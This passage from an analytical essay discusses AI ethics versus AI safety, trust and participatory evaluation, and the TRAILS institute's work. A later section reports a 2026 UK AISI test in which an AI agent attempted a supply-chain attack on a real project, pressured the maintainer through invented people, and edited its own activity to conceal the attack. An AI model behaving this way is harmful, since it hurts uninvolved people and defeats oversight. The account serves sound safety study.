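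He was blunter in the Roadmap interview, published by February 2024. He said he did not "subscribe to the existential risk camp" and saw "zero evidence" that the world was remotely close to a rogue AI killing everyone because people stood in its way. He said AI was already harming people, and the real concern for the future was "a bad guy with an AI, not bad AI". He was baffled that anyone could look at ChatGPT and imagine killer robots when "we can barely get a robot arm to pick up a plate".

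AI progress has made some of this out of date. Agents now do long tasks with little supervision, and researchers have documented models that deceive people and cheat without being asked to. Christiano gave the example of a UK government test in which an AI agent deceived the maintainer of a real software project. This is evidence of the kind of behaviour that Daumé then considered science fiction, though it doesn't show that human extinction is near. It also undermines his contrast between bad people and bad AI, because the late o3 checkpoint was breaking its promises before anyone had tampered with its beliefs.

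Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with or controlling it, so the argument does not depend on the robot arm.

Daumé's concern about misuse has held up much better. Fattahi cites the international report's findings that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions and that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. Many safety researchers work on these dangers, which can arise without a rogue system.

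He is not known to have addressed the question of a takeover again. In *AI, Language, and Ethics with Hal Daumé III*, an undated Sorbonne University interview from a sabbatical in Paris, he said that the ideas of AI saving everyone and AI destroying everyone are both caricatures. That remark is milder in tone and gives no probability. His August 2026 statement, reported by Ventsias, is about governance, accountability and public trust.

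### Present harms and future catastrophe

Daumé's case for dealing with present harms does not depend on how capable AI becomes. A family that receives a racist mortgage offer from a bank's software has already been wronged, and he could point to remedies, including best practice, new regulation and enforcement of existing rules. A safety researcher can accept all of this and still reply that nobody could undo an AI takeover, so any work to prevent one has to be done beforehand, while the evidence is still incomplete.

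Much of the dispute is therefore about probability. If a catastrophe is as remote as Daumé supposed in 2023, a large research effort to prevent it takes money and talent from people who need help now. But someone who accepted Christiano's figure of a 10% chance within a year could hardly put the problem off until society had dealt with biased software. If Christiano is right about the timing, a takeover also endangers people alive today, so the contrast between present and future is much weaker.

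Daumé agreed with the "existential risk crowd" on one point, telling Roadmap that today's systems are often "pretty underconstrained". The image generator, for example, has to infer what to leave out when nobody thought to specify it. He described alignment as a problem of common ground, in which people need a way to communicate such expectations to a machine so that it follows them.

This covers only part of what safety researchers mean by alignment. An image generator that puts a naked person in a family scene may lack information about what people find acceptable, and asking more people would help supply it. In the transcript, however, the late o3 checkpoint recalled what OpenAI's leadership wanted and did the opposite, because training had made the score a stronger influence. Broader consultation could produce a better account of what people want, but developers would still need a way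 to make the system act on it when the grader rewards something else.

At a scientific meeting in 2024, Daumé raised another difficulty that safety researchers share. He said in the University of Maryland's *Large Language Models* that developers no longer build narrow models, and that because the new ones can supposedly do anything, "it's hard to test everything".

### Between AI ethics and AI safety

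TRAILS is closer to AI ethics than to AI safety in its vocabulary and priorities, but its research includes topics that both communities claim. When Carroll asked what the institute would do, Daumé's answer included two questions that would also fit in a safety laboratory: how AI systems can communicate what they are good and bad at, and how outsiders can audit them.

Daumé also has funding from a programme with explicit safety aims. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds research, lists him in *Hal Daumé III* as a grantee of its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, but does not name his project. Its 2026 call for proposals asked for work on why models learn goals that fail under pressure, on measurements and interventions that control what systems learn as well as what they output, and on overseeing systems with superhuman capabilities.

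The grant does not show that Daumé has changed his mind about existential risk, because the programme funds varied work. It supports, for example, a $300,000 project on whether language models engage in motivated reasoning (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science cohort, apparently an earlier round of the same programme, included both Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

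Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how much the AI ethics and AI safety communities overlap. They collected 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two largest conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they drew 1,780 papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to map which terms occur together and to group papers by topic, then classified the risks and remedies by hand.

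The resulting map partly fits the usual division between present harms and anticipated risks, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found considerable overlap. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility (whether other researchers can repeat a result) and inadequate governance.

Their method has limits that matter for TRAILS. They worked from titles and abstracts, where the same word can refer to different problems. "Transparency" might mean telling a borrower why a bank refused her a loan, or tracing the computation inside a model. They also left out blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work. And they sorted papers largely by where they appeared, which works poorly for an institute that publishes across several disciplines.

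Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities can deal with their differences. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, work side by side without discussing what divides them, or practise "critical bridging", which means discussing their disagreements openly and looking for problems to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, and suggest debates, joint attempts to find a system's weaknesses, and evaluations that both sides design.

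In the Roadmap interview, Daumé dismissed the existential risk argument as material for a science fiction novel, but a few sentences later he found a problem that he shared with the people who make it. The easiest arrangement within TRAILS would be for the two kinds of work to proceed side by side, with Shilton's group consulting communities while Goldstein's works on algorithms. To combine them, researchers might ask tenants or patients what a grader should reward, and then use a test like Højmark's to find out whether the model had learned to serve those people or only to score well with the grader.

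## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Researchers who combined the two kinds of work would first have to agree on what "trustworthy" means. NIST's framework treats trustworthiness as a set of characteristics of a system, and safety researchers do much the same when they score a model's behaviour. *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one view among several. Broniatowski and Aaronson, two of TRAILS's leaders, co-wrote the paper.

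### Trustworthiness as a property or a relation

Governments have adopted "trustworthy AI" as a goal without agreeing on what it means. Broniatowski and colleagues deny that this is a technical gap. In their account, people define the term differently because they have different ideas of how anyone could know that something deserves trust. They call trust a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. They describe four worldviews:

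- In the technocratic worldview, trust is a matter of metrology, the science of measurement.
- In the relational worldview, it is a matter of people's agency and of a social contract.
- In the critical worldview, talk of trust has to be set against the question of who holds power.
- In the pragmatic worldview, trust comes from "pedestrian verification", or roughly, everyday checking.

To assess software that refuses a loan, a technocrat would measure how often it misjudges applicants. Someone with the relational view would look at how applicants and bank staff deal with each other and with the software. A critic would ask who gains if applicants trust the bank. A pragmatist might try the software on a few cases she already knew.

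Alexa Alice Joubin, the second author, defends the relational view. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), she sees trust as a dynamic between the user and the AI application that emerges from taking part in processes. Participation would then be part of trust itself, as well as a means of gaining it.

The evidence for the four worldviews is a discussion among leaders of institutes at GW. Such a discussion can reveal differences that a shared definition would hide, but it cannot show how common each worldview is, whether there are only four, or whether a nurse or a loan applicant would recognise any of them. Institute leaders are also not the people TRAILS most wants to hear from.

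Other researchers have found similar differences. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) compared how computer science, sociology, philosophy and law understand trust in AI, and found that computer scientists often treat trust as a set of system properties to formalise and evaluate. The research institute Data & Society (2025) says that trust in AI and in measuring equipment develops partly through political struggles over expertise.

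The two views disagree less if trust is distinguished from trustworthiness. Trust is a relation, since somebody has to do the trusting. Trustworthiness depends partly on facts such as how often the lending software misjudges applicants, which nobody's worldview changes. People still have to decide which mistakes matter and how many are too many. A relation between user and system also leaves out anyone who never chose to use the system, such as a passer-by hit by a self-driving car.

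### Whether participation improves AI systems

Madaio's workshops in South Asia are a good test of how far measurement can go without asking anyone. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the study. Madaio is one of its four authors, all at Google Research. The team recruited 37 people through local research partners: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts about their own culture, and a researcher generated the images. They commented on their images individually, then met in groups for about four hours to compare judgments and try new prompts.

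From these discussions the researchers drew five dimensions for judging an image:

- incorrectness, when a physical thing looks wrong, as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower did
- missingness, when expected things are absent, such as beaches in pictures of an island
- specificity, when the image shows a neighbouring culture, for example a sari from another region
- coherence, when the parts do not belong together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple
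- connotation, when the image implies something unwelcome, as when every Pakistani man has a beard

A program could check the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but it would have much more trouble with the boats, because the participants were relying on knowledge that nobody had written down. Some could not put it into words either, and said only that an image had "a vibe". The five dimensions, which GW Today called metrics, are closer to headings under which an informed person can judge.

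The participants also disagreed with each other. In Pakistan, one thought pictures of women should show traditional clothes because only a small minority dressed otherwise. Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. The workshop helped people work out what they wanted, but it did not always produce a single answer that Google could build in.

Qadri and colleagues show that participation can change what evaluators look for. They studied evaluation, so they did not test whether using the five dimensions would help a developer build a better image generator.

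An earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), did train a model on principles supplied by the public. It was a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and the model learns by judging its own answers against them. For this experiment, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers used the votes to choose statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

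This is the clearest evidence here that public input can measurably change a model without making it perform worse. But it is one experiment with one population, and it does not separate the effect of consulting the public from the effect of the principles, since a few experts might have written the same list and got the same reduction in bias. The researchers also rewrote the public's input, so the model learned the researchers' version of what the public wanted.

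A good constitution also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In early 2025, *C3AI* pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle. Public participation depends on technical safety work here, because a public that has voted for a principle needs to know whether the model follows it.

Later work has moved towards evaluation. Samiksha, a project in India, is a benchmark for chatbots that answer health questions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* describes how community feedback shapes what the benchmark covers, how its makers build it and how they score the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts this with the usual approach, in which AI researchers define good performance and then test for it. Samiksha also automates much of the testing,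 which partly answers the objection that consultation is too slow. The benchmark makes failures easier to see, but developers still have to fix them.

There is no known comparable measurement from TRAILS's own projects. The August 2026 grant announcements only describe aims, and Shilton's review with Magana Arango covers other people's projects. The institute itself has therefore left its central prediction, that participation brings trust into line with trustworthiness, largely untested.

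The best-known criticism of participation comes from scholars who share many of TRAILS's concerns. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned that involving communities can be extractive. A company can take people's knowledge and time, often without paying, and then present its product as approved by the community. Much of the participation they describe is ordinary labour, such as labelling data, done by people who may not know what they are contributing to.

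Both experiments are open to some of this criticism. The workshop participants could tell Google what was wrong with its pictures but could not make Google change them, and the Americans who voted on principles could not make Anthropic adopt the result.

A defender of participation can reply that the criticism applies to participation without pay or power, and that leaving people out gives them even less of both. The alternative to a flawed consultation is usually that the developers decide alone. This is a good argument if organisers accept that they must then pay participants, say beforehand which decisions are open, and publish what changed and what they rejected. By that standard, Australia's published response to its AI consultation was worth more than a friendlier workshop with no response.

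### An attack that nobody asked for

In all these cases the developers lacked information or had no reason to use it. The UK government test that Christiano cited in his lecture is harder to explain with the participatory view, because an AI agent did something nobody involved had wanted.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after release. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

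In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will download. It chose an open-source project unrelated to the exercise, submitted the code for approval and invented people to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

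AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising under these conditions. The conditions explain how the attack was possible but not fully why the agent attempted it, because some agents targeted outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

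AISI's researchers then tried to find out what had gone wrong in the model. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They let some copies of the model carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet, and asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

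With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, copies that continued the task still attacked every time. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could state the relevant norm when asked, but broke it while working. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

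Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking its target was part of the exercise. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in any model favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of motivated reasoning. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the reasoning may have caused the attack or only justified a plan already under way. Either way, an explanation from the model would have misled anyone who relied on it, however well it fitted their values.

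Anthropic's replays suggest that timing matters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, evidence that the developers were real stopped it in only 5% of replays.

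AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
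| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, and AISI cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that its tool results were fabricated. These percentages measure how the models behaved in a particular setting that some of them had partly recognized as artificial, so they support the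 technocratic worldview less well than they seem to.

### What the maintainer could have contributed

Open-source maintainers could have told AISI to keep its agents away from their projects without understanding reinforcement learning. They could also have asked for a rule against involving anyone who had not agreed to take part. AISI's instructions contained no specific warning about the open internet or about manipulating people, because the institute thought models with alignment training did not need one. In the replays, an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, while 16 pieces of information about the victim had not. The prohibition might have worked even better in the original instructions, but nobody tested that.

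They could also have disputed the decision to allow internet access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. AISI and the model developers benefited from a realistic test, while outsiders bore much of the risk without knowing it. TRAILS makes a very similar complaint about AI in general. Maintainers could have asked for means of redress as well, such as a contact at the institute, prompt notice and payment for their time. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to clean up what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved, but only after the attack.

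AISI could have learned some of this from ordinary professional practice, without holding workshops. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." He said a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents.

The rest was technical. A rule that an agent breaks in 3 of 25 runs is not a safeguard when the agent can do serious harm, and more consultation would not make the agent follow it. AISI is building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. AISI (2026) says in its account of the investigation that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Researchers also need to find out why a model that recognises harm in an answer ignores it when carrying out a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment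 training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this.

People outside the laboratory protected the project. The maintainer read the code and rejected it, and a member of the public opened it in a secure environment and recognized what it was. They had been drawn into a safety test without being asked. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

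### What obedience would leave open

If the technical work succeeded completely and an AI system always did what its operator told it to, it would have stayed inside the simulated network in the July test because AISI wanted it to. The maintainer would have been safe only because what AISI wanted happened to suit them. A criminal with the same obedient agent could order the same attack, and it would carry out the attack more reliably than Mythos 5 did.

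Making a model act as intended doesn't settle whose intentions it should follow. A Pakistani participant in the Google workshops said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures of the country, whereas the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. An image generator that follows instructions could produce either, so someone would still have to choose the default.

Participation can bring such choices into the open, but it needs a rule for settling them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public constitution as a route to more democratic alignment, but also as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The experience of a participant from Kashmir shows the difficulty with majority rule. When she used image generators, their attempts at showing diversity in India produced Muslim women in hijabs, who are the majority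 where she lives, and left out Muslim women without hijabs and women of other faiths. A national vote on what diversity means could easily go against her. People in her position may need rights that do not depend on the result of a consultation, just as a law against discrimination protects a loan applicant even if most of the bank's customers would be content to see her refused.
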